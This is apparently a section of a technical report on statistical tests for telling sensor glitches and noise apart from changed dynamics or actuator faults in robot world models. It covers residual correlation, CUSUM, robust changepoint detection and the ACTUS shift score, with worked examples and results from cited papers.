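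Willsky found that templates for simple additive faults often detect other faults. For example, a change in a sensor's gain looks like an offset that varies with the measured quantity. The alarm is useful, but the estimated offset size is meaningless. Willsky also notes that the number of possible starting times for a fault grows with every step, so engineers usually consider only a recent window.

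The score assumes that normal residuals are independent, as they are for a Kalman filter with the right model and gain. But when the sensor is noisy, a direct predictor's normal residuals tend to reverse sign. If sensor noise is the only noise and A = 0.9, this raises the average glitch score in normal operation by about half, so the test would report too many glitches. The monitor first has to remove this correlation, as Penacho Riveiros and colleagues do by rescaling the residuals with their full covariance.

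### When the noise continues

A sensor that has become permanently noisy produces a false reading at every step, so each residual mixes the start of one error with the reversal of the last. The reversals still leave an average trace. With an accurate model, neighbouring residuals of a direct predictor have a covariance of −A R, as shown earlier, where R is the variance of the observation noise. Dividing this by the variance of a residual gives the lag-one correlation:

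correlation = −A R / ((1 + A²) R + Q)

where Q is the variance of the process noise. The correlation is most negative when Q = 0, and since 1 + A² is never smaller than 2A, it cannot fall below −0.5. It reaches −0.5 when A = 1, which is nearly the case for any quantity that changes little between readings.

Process noise weakens the reversal because each random movement of the state enters only one error. With A = 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring errors is −0.50 without process noise, −0.32 when Q equals R, and −0.10 when Q is about seven times R. The reversal also requires a positive A. If a sensor samples a vibration about twice per cycle, A is negative, and sensor noise makes neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign.

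Monopoli, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation for Condition Monitoring of Power Converters*, derive the same pattern for a circuit that steps down voltage. They checked it on a simulated recording in which the voltage noise was larger than the ripple. Neighbouring residuals had the correlation the formula predicts, and residuals further apart had no significant correlation.

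They then filtered the residuals to remove this correlation and estimated the circuit's parameters from the result. On a real converter, the method detected a deliberate reduction in output capacitance and correctly estimated the other parameters as unchanged. This comes close to separating sensor noise from changed dynamics, but the predictions came from known circuit equations rather than a learned world model.

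### A steady bias gives runs of one sign

A steady bias has the opposite effect, since it pushes every residual the same way. The two ten-step windows in the previous section had equal energy, and their signs separate them:

| Window | Residuals | Sign changes | Lag-one correlation around zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +3, −1, −2, +1, 0, −3, +2, +1, −2, +1 | 6 of 8 (ignoring the zero) | −0.32 |
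| Steady bias | +2, +2, +1, +2, +2, +2, +2, +1, +2, +2 | 0 of 9 | +0.82 |

The last column is the sum of the products of neighbouring residuals divided by the sum of squares. Most statistical software subtracts the window's mean first, which would give the biased window a correlation of −0.28 and make it look much like the noisy one. A monitor should instead measure residuals from their normal mean, which is close to zero for a good model.

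### Three tests for order in the residuals

**Runs of signs.** A run is a series of consecutive residuals with the same sign. If normal residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of neighbouring pairs should differ in sign. Many short runs suggest reversal, and a few long ones suggest persistence. Nine neighbouring pairs with no sign change, as in the biased window, would occur by chance in about one of every 512 windows.

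The textbook runs test takes the numbers of positive and negative residuals as given and checks only whether their order looks random. A constant bias changes these counts but not necessarily the order, so the test can miss it. Comparing the fraction of sign changes with one half avoids this problem.

Counting signs also limits the influence of extreme values. In the previous section, one glitch of size 10 among 100 readings changed the variance and covariance as much as doubling the sensor's noise variance did, but it could flip at most two signs. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) examines how outliers of both kinds cause false alarms and missed changes in ordinary tests for changed parameters, and uses truncation to limit their effect.

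**Ljung–Box.** This test combines the correlations at several lags into one number:

n (n + 2) × [r₁² / (n − 1) + r₂² / (n − 2) + … + r_h² / (n − h)]

Here n is the number of residuals and r_k is the correlation between residuals k steps apart. If the residuals are independent, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. For 100 residuals with r₁ = −0.32, the first lag alone gives 10.6, above the 5% threshold of 3.8. Using ten lags raises the threshold to 18.3, and the other nine add mostly chance variation because sensor noise correlates a direct predictor's residuals only at the first lag.

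Squaring the correlations also discards their sign. A correlation of +0.32 gives the same result as −0.32, so the test can show that the residuals are correlated but not whether they reverse or repeat. A monitor still has to check the sign of r₁.

**Innovation whiteness.** Control engineers call the residuals of a Kalman filter innovations. A sequence is white if its values are uncorrelated over time, and a filter with the right model and gain has white innovations. Willsky credits Mehra and Peschon (1971) with proposing whiteness and chi-squared tests of the innovations to detect faults. A simple test computes the correlation at each lag and checks whether it lies within about 2/√n of zero, as about 95% of the correlations do in a white sequence of n values.

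### How many steps the tests need

A correlation of size r exceeds the 2/√n limit once n reaches about 4/r², which gives a quick estimate of the data required. The last column of the table gives the corresponding n for a test that uses only the signs of normally distributed residuals.

| True lag-one correlation | Neighbours that differ in sign | Steps, using the correlation | Steps, using only signs |
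|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 67% | 16 | 36 |
| −0.32 | 60% | 39 | 93 |
| −0.10 | 53% | 400 | 980 |

A robot that takes 50 steps a second would have about a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 after about a third of a second, or one of −0.1 after about eight seconds. Raising that chance to 80% takes up to twice as many steps.

These numbers apply when the normal correlation is zero. A direct predictor with a noisy sensor normally has a negative correlation, so the useful signal is a change from that baseline. With R = 1, Q = 0.6 and A = 0.9, the normal correlation is −0.37. If R then doubles, the correlation falls only to −0.43. Even with the baseline known exactly, that shift takes around 900 steps to reach two standard errors. The rise in error variance would be visible much sooner, so the correlation is more useful for explaining an alarm than for raising it.

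### A filtering predictor shrinks the reversal

A filtering predictor lets only part of each false reading into the next prediction, so the reversal is weaker. For a filter with a fixed gain K, let V be the variance of the true state minus the predicted state. The covariance of neighbouring residuals is then

A × (V − K (V + R))

This is zero when K = V / (V + R), the Kalman filter's gain. *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (2025) gives the general result that correlations at all lags vanish when the gain is optimal. The table compares the two kinds of predictor with A = 0.9. A gain of 0.5 is optimal for the normal noise levels in the first row.

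| Situation | Direct predictor | Filtering predictor (K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (R = 1, Q = 0.6) | −0.37 | 0 |
| Noisier sensor (R = 2, Q = 0.6) | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| More random motion (R = 1, Q = 1.6) | −0.26 | +0.17 |

With this filter, no amount of sensor noise could push the correlation below −0.27. But the two causes now produce correlations of opposite sign, although they raise the residual variance by exactly the same amount. If A is positive, a negative correlation means that the filter corrects too much, and a positive one means that it corrects too little. For this simple filter, the sign of the correlation can therefore show whether to lower or raise the gain, which residual size alone could not.

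The test is less conclusive when something other than the gain could be wrong. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics of the Process Noise* (Almuhaihi and Bernstein, 2026) proves that, if a linear system's observation noise is white, the optimal filter's innovations are white only when the process noise is white too. The paper's filter therefore learns how the process noise is correlated over time by adjusting a model of it until the innovations are uncorrelated. In simulations of a pendulum, this filter was about as accurate as one given the correct noise model in advance. But it attributes all the correlation to the process noise. If the sensor's errors were correlated, as in a gyroscope whose bias wanders, the filter would probably learn a disturbance that doesn't exist.

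White innovations do not prove that the filter's model is correct either. McDaniel (1972) showed that a steady-state Kalman filter can have white innovations without being optimal. In the single-channel example, doubling both R and Q leaves the best gain at 0.5 and the correlation at zero, although the residuals are larger on average.

### Readings that alternate when nothing is wrong

Some sensor channels have correlated errors even when the sensor works properly. Joint velocities computed from successive encoder angles are one example. If one angle reads too high, the first velocity is too high and the next too low, so neighbouring velocity errors have a correlation of −0.5. A direct predictor that takes these velocities as input adds a second reversal. With A = 0.9 and no process noise, the correlation is then −0.67 between neighbouring residuals and +0.17 between residuals two steps apart.

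White sensor noise can't produce a correlation below −0.5, so a value of −0.67 suggests that the software computes the channel from differences. A monitor designed on the assumption that healthy residuals are white would flag this channel permanently. Smoothing the velocities can instead make their errors look like a steady bias, because neighbouring values then share readings with the same sign.

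Ignoring such correlations can lead a test to attribute measurement error to dynamics, as Ayoubi and Piramoon (2026) show in *SPIRAL-PO*. Their method identifies which physical effects act on a spinning rotor from measurements of its sideways movement alone. It needs accelerations, which it would ordinarily get by differentiating the position readings twice. Tests that treated the resulting errors as independent more often reported physical effects that the simulation did not contain.

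Better statistics reduced this problem but did not remove it. Ayoubi and Piramoon's own tests allow for the correlation, and they never detected cubic stiffness when the simulation omitted it. But in 15–25% of runs, they still detected a gyroscopic effect that the simulation had omitted, partly because the effects of the rotor's unmeasured tilt depend on its past. On a laboratory rotor, the method found both effects under the assumption that the rotor slowed at a constant rate. With the measured speed, it found only a stiffening that depended on speed.

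The simplest precaution is to record each channel's normal correlation before deployment and then check for deviations from it. This baseline has to match the current operating conditions, since A and the process noise may change when a robot goes from standing to running.

### Changed dynamics can also reverse

A change in the correlation between successive errors, even from the right baseline, doesn't by itself identify sensor noise. In the previous section's comparison, doubling the sensor's noise variance lowered the correlation from −0.32 to −0.39, and so did making the state keep only 50% of its value at each step, as extra friction might. With the extra friction, the old model predicts too much movement, so a random push in one direction leads to an error in the other direction one step later.

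The residual variances differ, but a monitor could use that difference only if it were given the expected noise level. Less friction instead raises the correlation. If the state keeps 97% of its value rather than 90%, the correlation rises to −0.26, which could be mistaken for the effect of extra random motion. The weak motor can also produce alternating errors when its commands alternate, so a monitor needs the commands as well as the signs of the errors.

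Correlation methods that estimate the noise variances have the same problem. *Unobservable Systems* (2025) describes one, the measurement difference method, that remains unbiased when a linear system's equations vary over time. It would suit a world model whose sensitivity A changes with the state, but it still requires knowing those changing equations and the inputs.

### Evidence from learned models

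*Kalman-Takens filtering in the presence of dynamical noise* (2016) applies the idea to a filter that has no equations for the system and forecasts by finding similar stretches of past readings. It estimates Q and R separately from two statistics of the current and previous innovations. In one test, its root-mean-square error was 3.29, against 3.21 for a filter with the system's equations. This suggests that the method doesn't require hand-written dynamics, although the filter takes no actions, unlike a reinforcement-learning agent.

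No published work on world-model agents appears to have tested whether sign reversal or lag-one correlation can separate sensor noise from changed dynamics. The closest papers use other features of the residual. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* uses the residual's direction across the model's outputs, which responds more strongly to small shifts than residual energy does, but it doesn't use the residual's sign from one step to the next. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* follows the residual through whole episodes but reports only its size. Its measurements therefore can't show whether successive errors pointed the same way, even when the camera was moved, which is a lasting sensor fault.

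## Persistence: waiting to see whether the error lasts

A glitch spoils one or a few readings, while a weakened motor stays weak, so a monitor can wait to see whether the errors continue. Statisticians have built tests on this idea since the 1950s, and several world-model agents now use them.

Waiting can rule out a brief sensor glitch or a shove. But a permanently noisier sensor and a weak motor both keep the residual energy high, so a monitor that checks only whether the error lasts will eventually raise the same alarm for both. During the wait, the robot may also be acting on a model that no longer fits.

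### CUSUM: adding up the excess

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It starts from some measure of error, such as the residual energy or a training loss. Let z(t) be the number of standard deviations by which this measure exceeds its normal average. Then

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. In normal operation z averages zero, so the allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero at every step. If the error rises by more than k and stays there, the sum climbs.

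The detector in Yang's *Changepoint-Aware World Models* subtracts k = 0.5 from each value of z, adds the result to a running sum, and raises an alarm when the sum passes h = 8. If z rises to 1 and stays there, each value adds 0.5, so the sum passes 8 at the seventeenth value. But a single glitch with z = 9 adds 8.5 and sets off the alarm at once, so the detector doesn't wait to see whether an error that large lasts.

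A simple fix is to clip each z at 3 before adding it to the sum. Each value can then add at most 2.5, so a single glitch can't cause an alarm unless the sum is already above 5.5. Starting from zero, an alarm takes four extreme values in a row, because three bring the sum only to 7.5.

| Event | Values until the alarm, plain | Values until the alarm, clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise of 1 standard deviation | 17 | 17 |
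| Steady rise of 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Steady rise of 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Single glitch of 9 | 1 | No alarm |

Clipping does not delay the detection of small changes, but detecting a very large one takes three extra values, which may matter for a robot that is falling over.

The predictor also affects how long an event appears to last. With a direct predictor, a glitch disturbs two residuals, and the clipped sum reaches only 5. A slow filtering predictor spreads an event over more residuals. In the earlier single-channel example with a gain of 0.25, a push of 10 produces residuals of +10, +6.8, +4.6 and +3.1. If normal residuals have a variance of 1, all four energies exceed the clipping point, so the test raises an alarm at the fourth residual even though the push lasted one step. A monitor on such a predictor needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging brief pushes as lasting changes.

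The allowance k determines which changes the test can find. For normally distributed values, the best k is half the size of the rise. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, warn that the test can have almost no power against changes less than half as large as the one it assumes. With k = 0.5, these are rises below 0.5 standard deviations. Their algorithm avoids having to choose k by keeping the sum for every possible size of change at once. Even so, processing the millionth observation takes only about as much work as evaluating 15 quadratic formulas.

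### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real alarms. The table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed values with k = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Average number of values between false alarms | Average delay after a rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 24 |

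Raising the threshold is a good trade, because each increase of 4 adds about eight values to the delay and makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer.

The classical theory states this in terms of the log-likelihood ratio, which measures at each step how much more probable the new value is after the change than under normal conditions. For a rise of one standard deviation, this ratio is z − 0.5, so Yang's settings amount to a likelihood test for a rise of that size.

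Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, set out two results about such sums. Lorden showed in 1971 that a threshold of ln(1/α) keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α per step. Lai later showed that, for small α, the worst average delay is then approximately

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D

where D is the KL divergence between the distributions after and before the change. A threshold of 8 therefore guarantees an average of at least 2,980 values between false alarms, and the 19,000 in the table shows how cautious that guarantee is. For a rise of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, which gives the delay of 16.

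D is proportional to the square of the change. A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation has a D of about 0.03, so even a test designed for it would need around 256 values to detect it at the same threshold.

A better algorithm can't remove this wait. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) prove that, for streams of discrete outcomes, a detector that keeps its chance of a false alarm below a small δ has an expected delay of at least roughly ln(1/δ) / D. They also note that an outlier can trigger false alarms in likelihood-ratio tests. Lorden's guarantee holds only if the normal data follow the assumed distribution, and a distribution fitted to clean readings gives almost no probability to the readings a loose connector produces.

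### MBCD: a library of dynamics models

Alegre and colleagues built these sums into an agent called MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection). It stores one dynamics model and one policy for each set of conditions, or context, that it has met. Each dynamics model is an ensemble of neural networks that predicts the mean and variance of the next state and reward. At every step, MBCD does the following:

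1. For each stored model, compute the log-likelihood ratio between that model and the current one for the latest transition, and add it to that model's running sum.
2. Update one further sum, which represents a context that no stored model fits.
3. If any sum passes the threshold, switch to the context with the largest sum. If this is the new context, create a model for it and start its policy as a copy of the current one.

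MBCD computes the sums with a multivariate CUSUM, which combines all the predicted quantities into one likelihood. It also needs a warm-up period in each new context, because a half-trained model would make the sums meaningless. It uses disagreement within the ensemble to determine when the model is ready.

Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with joint faults, a headwind and changes in the target speed. The sums usually crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change. When earlier conditions returned, MBCD reused the stored model and policy. After training, it performed nearly as well as an agent that was told of each change immediately, even when the conditions changed every 25 steps.

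MBCD did not create a separate model for the headwind because the wind changed the transitions too little. It kept using its default model, and the reward hardly fell. A real, lasting change in the dynamics therefore does not always warrant an alarm.

MBCD's threshold was 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. That sounds like complete protection, but it protects only against ordinary noise. For the new-context sum, MBCD compares the current model with an imaginary one whose prediction misses every channel by δ standard deviations. Each step then adds

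½ × (sum of squared standardised errors − δ² × number of channels)

This is a CUSUM on the residual energy. Half-Cheetah has 18 channels, made up of 17 readings and a reward. With δ = 2, one reading that is 20 standard deviations off would add about 170 to the sum in a single step and start a new context. Clipping would prevent this, but Alegre and colleagues do not describe any.

They list noisy and missing sensors among the sources of changing conditions, so giving a faulty sensor its own context is consistent with their design. That mistake does less harm because the agent keeps the old dynamics model. Once the sensor works again, the old model's sum should rise and the agent should switch back to it. An agent that deletes old experience after an alarm can't recover this way.

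### A CUSUM inside DreamerV3

Yang applies the test to DreamerV3's dynamics loss, the prior–posterior divergence described earlier. This loss also changes while the agent is still learning, so a fixed baseline would soon go out of date. Yang therefore standardises each value against a rolling baseline, the mean and standard deviation of a window of 100 earlier values that ends five values before the current one. The detector takes one value every 100 frames, smooths the series lightly, and can't raise an alarm during its first 60 steps.

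In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, which is only two to ten detector values, and none of the runs had an earlier false alarm. If the sum started near zero, z must have averaged more than 4.5 in the fastest run and more than 1.3 in the slowest, so the change was large for this detector.

Using the training loss as the signal probably helps against glitches, because the loss is averaged over a batch of stored transitions. If one corrupted reading in a batch of 1,000 transitions has 100 times the normal loss, the average rises by only about 10%. Yang also tried using the surprise at each new transition, but found it too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably.

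The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. All three runs started from the same trained agent. If they followed the schedule of Yang's main experiment, each had 40,000 frames before the change, and together they gave about 1,000 usable detector values. No false alarms in 1,000 values is compatible with a true rate of one in 340, or one every 34,000 frames. Yang lists calibration to a target false-alarm rate as future work. The closed-loop test did not cover weakened motors or faulty sensors.

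### Change detection that tolerates outliers

Statisticians have studied the confusion between outliers and changes more directly. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) uses readings from a probe lowered into a borehole. The signal jumps when the probe enters a new layer of rock, and drill operators want to know this immediately. But the probe sometimes malfunctions and gives a short burst of very low readings. Many earlier analyses used data with these bursts already removed, but a robot has to work with data that still contains them.

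The method divides the series into segments, each with its own level. It chooses the division that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the readings and their segment's level, plus a fixed penalty β for each additional segment. Because the distances are squared, an extreme reading can add so much to the total that giving it its own segment lowers the total, even with the added penalties. The method then reports two changes, one on each side of the reading.

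Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that this happens with any loss that grows without limit, including the absolute error and the Huber loss, two standard choices for data with outliers. The loss on an extreme enough reading always exceeds the fixed penalty β. They therefore cap the loss at C, so that all readings beyond a certain distance add the same amount. Every segment must then be longer than β / C readings, because treating the readings in a shorter one as outliers would add less than β.

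For the borehole data, they capped the loss at 4 times the noise variance and set β to 70 times the variance, which makes the minimum length 17.5 readings. When they processed the data in the order a drill would receive it, the method found most changes after 21 to 27 readings and one faint change after 40. It reported no change at the bursts. Raising the cap would shorten the wait, but the method would then mistake shorter bursts for changes. By design, it cannot detect a real change that lasts fewer than 18 readings.

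Clipping the values in a CUSUM gives similar protection against one extreme reading, but it ignores whether the unusual readings agree with each other. For example, clipping at 3 makes the values 9, 25, 14, 40 identical to the values 9.0, 9.4, 8.7, 9.2. The capped loss treats the two sets very differently, because one new level fits the second set closely and no level fits the first. Agreement between readings is useful evidence when a broken sensor gives erratic readings and a changed world gives consistent ones. It would mislead with a stuck sensor, whose readings agree perfectly, and with a weak motor, whose residuals vary with the commands.

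Bayesian online change-point detection keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of steps since the last change. At each step the current run either continues or ends, and the run lengths that predicted the new reading well gain probability. An outlier is unlikely under every long run, so the standard version tends to treat it as the start of a new run.

*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) introduced the first version of Bayesian online changepoint detection that resists outliers, but it was slow. In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) give extreme readings less weight while keeping the calculations exact, and their method is about ten times faster than the 2018 version. They tested it on ten artificial series, each with 600 readings, six changes and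 2% outliers.

| | Standard version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were real changes | 0.600 | 0.907 |
| Share of changes found | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Average delay (readings) | 1.05 | 1.64 |

About 40% of the standard version's alarms were false, against 9% for the robust one. Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness caused no delay, though the robust version's average delay was about half a reading longer. Delays varied too much across the ten series to make much of that difference. They also ran both versions on the Dow Jones index for a day in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard version reported three changes that day and the robust version none.

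These methods work best when bad readings are occasional. If a fraction η of the readings stays corrupted, waiting stops helping. Bhatt, Fang and Li (2022) show in *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* that their estimate of an average can have an error proportional to √η no matter how much data arrives, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. A change smaller than that error can go undetected indefinitely.

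*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) keeps re-estimating the matrix that maps one set of readings to the next, and monitors its largest eigenvalues instead of prediction errors. These eigenvalues describe how fast the system's movements fade and oscillate. Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues argue that it may be hard to tell changed dynamics from changed noise using prediction errors.

One test of CHASM added outliers to a simulated system with two variables. Each series had 400 steps and one change in the dynamics, and a detection counted if it came within 50 steps of the change. Depending on the series, between 0% and 40% of the random inputs came from a distribution with three times the normal spread. Methods were scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of changes found, and 1 is perfect. CHASM scored 0.73, and the closest competitor, an error-based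 method by Tian and Safikhani, scored 0.62. With purely Gaussian noise they had scored 0.75 and 0.74, so the outliers hurt the error-based method much more. Each score comes from the settings that worked best for that method, which inflates all the scores.

The outliers in this test entered the state and carried over into later steps, so they correspond to shoves. A sensor glitch would affect CHASM differently, because noise in the readings flattens an estimated slope. In the earlier straight-line example, raising the sensor's noise variance from 1 to 3 would lower the estimate from 0.81 to about 0.68. The eigenvalue that CHASM monitors would therefore change even though the dynamics had not. Khamesi and colleagues did not test this case.

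### Conflicting reports about CUSUM

Yang's result seems to contradict *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, though the two set-ups differ in nearly every respect. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* calls CUSUM fundamentally unsuited to monitoring a world model's errors. In its experiments, the test had a false-positive rate above 95% with no sensor drift. The paper attributes this to CUSUM assuming steady noise when a world model's error rises and falls with the situation.

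| | *The Boiling Frog Threshold* | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Squared error of each new prediction | Dynamics loss from training updates |
| Sampling | Every step | Every 100 frames |
| Baseline | First 300 steps of each 1,000-step episode | Rolling, 100 values |
| World model | Fixed after training | Still learning |
| False alarms | Above 95% | None in three runs |

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* does not report its values of k and h, and these alone could explain the result. If the false-positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one alarm, the test could raise a false alarm at any of 700 steps in each episode. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a common textbook setting, about 87% of such episodes would contain a false alarm even if the values were independent and normally distributed. With a two-sided test, which also watches for falls, the figure would be 98%. Raising h to 8 lowers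 the one-sided figure to about 4%.

Squared errors raise the false-alarm rate further because their distribution is skewed. If the residual in one channel is normal, its standardised square exceeds 3 on about 2% of steps, compared with 0.1% for a normal variable. Even with h = 8, false alarms would then come every several hundred steps instead of every 19,000.

The paper's explanation is also plausible. A running robot is still speeding up at the start of an episode, so its first 300 steps may not represent the rest. If the later errors average 0.6 standard deviations above the baseline, the sum gains 0.1 per step and passes 8 after about 80 steps. Yang's detector would receive only about ten values in an episode of that length, and its baseline would rise with the errors.

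The 95% figure is evidence against running CUSUM on raw squared errors with a fixed baseline and unknown settings, but it doesn't show that CUSUM fails on world models in general. Yang's result doesn't show that CUSUM works reliably either, because so few values came before the change. A fair comparison would run both baselines on the same stream of errors with the same threshold, and neither paper does this.

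The rolling baseline absorbs real changes along with the learning curve. With Yang's settings, a lasting jump of one standard deviation takes 19 values to detect instead of 17, because the new level has begun to enter the baseline. A jump of less than about 0.85 standard deviations becomes part of the baseline before the sum reaches 8, so only chance fluctuations could then set off the alarm.

The test with a rolling baseline is worst at detecting slow changes. Suppose wear in a joint raises the loss by one standard deviation every 50,000 frames. The rolling average trails the current value by about 5,500 frames, so z averages 0.1, below the allowance of 0.5. The sum keeps returning to zero as the loss climbs, whereas a test with a fixed baseline would raise the alarm after about 34,000 frames. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. An agent that has finished learning could run both tests,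 using the rolling baseline for sudden changes and a fixed one, recorded at deployment, for slow ones. The fixed-baseline test would need a higher threshold and a signal averaged over many steps to avoid the false alarms in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*.

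## Actions, parameters and channels: what the error depends on

A weak motor can look like a noisy sensor if a monitor examines only the size and order of the errors. In an example made for this report, a motor loses half its gain, so each command produces half the expected movement, while the controller alternates between commands of +2 and −2.

| Step | Command | Expected movement | Actual movement | Residual |
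|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

The residuals average zero and change sign at every step, as errors from a noisy sensor tend to do. Such regular alternation would be suspicious, because white sensor noise can't make a direct predictor's lag-one correlation lower than −0.5. But if the residuals also contain independent noise with a variance of 1, their correlation is −0.5, the same as for a noisy sensor with A = 1.

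Comparing the residuals with the commands reveals the fault. A straight line through zero, fitted to the residuals as a function of the command, has the slope

Σ(command × residual) / Σ(command²) = −8 / 16 = −0.5

so the motor's gain has fallen by exactly 0.5. With the independent noise included, the slope has a standard error of about 0.11 after 20 steps, and the fault is still obvious. A noisy sensor would give a slope near zero, as long as the controller doesn't base its commands on the noisy readings.

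The regression also detects small faults much sooner than residual energy does. If the motor loses 10% of its gain, the slope reaches two standard errors after about 100 steps. The energy rises only from 1 to 1.04, a change that takes about 5,000 steps to detect with the same level of evidence.

### ACTUS: looking for errors that an actuator fault could cause

In a learned world model, a command affects many entries of the latent code at once, and the effect depends on the situation. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the regression to such models with a method called ACTUS. It looks for faults that transform every command in the same way, such as a slipped joint that turns each movement by 10 degrees. It considers four kinds of fault for movements in a plane (a rotation, a change in overall gain, unequal gains on the two axes, and a shear) and six for movements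 in three dimensions.

ACTUS keeps the world model frozen and gives it altered commands. If the model receives the command as a rotated actuator would have executed it, the change in its prediction shows how a rotation would affect the latent code. The test then has five steps:

1. Compute the residual r, the observed latent code minus the predicted one.
2. For each kind of fault, compute how far a small amount of it would move the prediction. These directions are the columns of a matrix J.
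3. Project the residual onto these directions: s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where Σ is the covariance of normal residuals. This is the shift score.
4. Compute F = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J, which measures how clearly each fault would show up under this command.
5. Add up the scores and the F matrices over a window to get S and a total F. Raise an alarm if the Rao statistic, Sᵀ F⁻¹ S / κ, passes a threshold.

The motor example has one channel and one kind of fault, so J is the command. After 20 steps with a noise variance of 1, S averages −40 and F is 80. The estimated fault, S / F, is −0.5, the same as the regression slope. The fault contributes 40² / 80 = 20 to the Rao statistic, far above the 5% threshold of 3.8.

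The factor κ corrects for normal errors that are correlated over time. For example, if a direct predictor has A = 0.9 and sensor noise is the only noise, its residuals tend to change sign when the alternating commands do. This doubles the variance of S, so κ should be about 2. Li and colleagues estimate κ from fault-free runs.

For larger faults, ACTUS repeats the fit with the commands altered by its current estimate of the fault, and five repetitions are enough in all the tested environments. After an alarm, the planner applies the opposite transformation to its commands. If the actuators turn every movement 10 degrees to the left, the planner aims 10 degrees to the right.

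### Why residual energy can fall when a motor weakens

Li and colleagues' Proposition 1 divides the change in expected residual energy into four parts:

(model bias)² + 2 × bias × shift + change in ordinary error + (shift)²

Here the shift is the fault's effect on the prediction, and the products account for the covariance of normal residuals. The first part exists even without a fault. The second is the product described earlier, which is negative when the fault opposes the model's bias. Calibrating the model on fault-free data removes both parts.

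Even after calibration, a fault can lower the prediction error. A weaker motor moves the robot less, and the model tends to make smaller errors on smaller movements. Suppose a latent code has 100 entries, each with a residual variance of 1 under normal conditions, so the energy (the sum of squared residuals) averages 100. If a weaker motor lowers the ordinary error's contribution by 10%, to 90, and the change in dynamics adds 5, the energy falls to 95.

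Only the last part grows with every fault, and it is tiny for small faults because it is squared. Energy also adds up noise from every channel, including those the fault doesn't affect. In the 10% loss example, adding 99 unaffected channels would raise the number of steps an energy test needs from 5,000 to 500,000. The score doesn't include those channels, so it still needs about 100 steps.

Li and colleagues tested 254 shifts on three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). The AUROC of the shift score was up to 0.38 higher than that of residual energy. For the weakest shifts in each setting, residual energy had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60. A value below 0.5 means faulty runs tended to have less energy than normal ones, which Proposition 1 allows. The theory also predicted the shift score's AUROC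 to within 0.05, so an engineer can estimate in advance how small a fault the monitor can detect.

The next table shows the success rates of the planner.

| Condition | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.873 | 0.520 |
| Fault, no correction | 0.650 | 0.378 |
| Fault, best of five methods that adapt the world model | 0.673 | 0.391 |
| Fault, ACTUS | 0.862 | 0.432 |
| Fault, planner told the true shift after the first block of actions | 0.864 | 0.440 |

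ACTUS did nearly as well as a planner that knew the true shift. Four of the five adaptation methods did worse than no correction on both tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods absorb the actuator fault into the predictor while fitting many parameters to little data. Correcting without waiting for an alarm lowered the success rate on Cube by 7.5 percentage points when there was no fault, because the estimator estimated a fault anyway.

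These success rates depend on pooling data from 50 episodes that share the same fault, so ACTUS could usually begin its correction after one block of actions. In a separate test on Cube, a single robot running episodes one after another took up to 16 episodes to reach 86% of the possible gain.

The method also worked on a real SO-101 robot arm. Li and colleagues shifted its base joint by 10 degrees without the joint encoders registering the change. ACTUS used the wrist camera's images to estimate a rotation of 10.1 degrees relative to fault-free data from the same session. Correcting for this rotation reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's normal variation between repeated reaches.

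An encoder with a wrong zero could have caused the same fault, because the servo would have driven the joint to the wrong angle while reading the right one. ACTUS found how the commands had changed, which was enough to correct them, but couldn't show which part had failed.

### What ACTUS does not test

ACTUS can identify only the kinds of fault on its list. A fault outside the list may leave residual energy that none of the listed faults explains, which ACTUS can flag without identifying the cause. Some generators, such as a rotation and a shear, are also hard to distinguish because they move the prediction in nearly the same direction.

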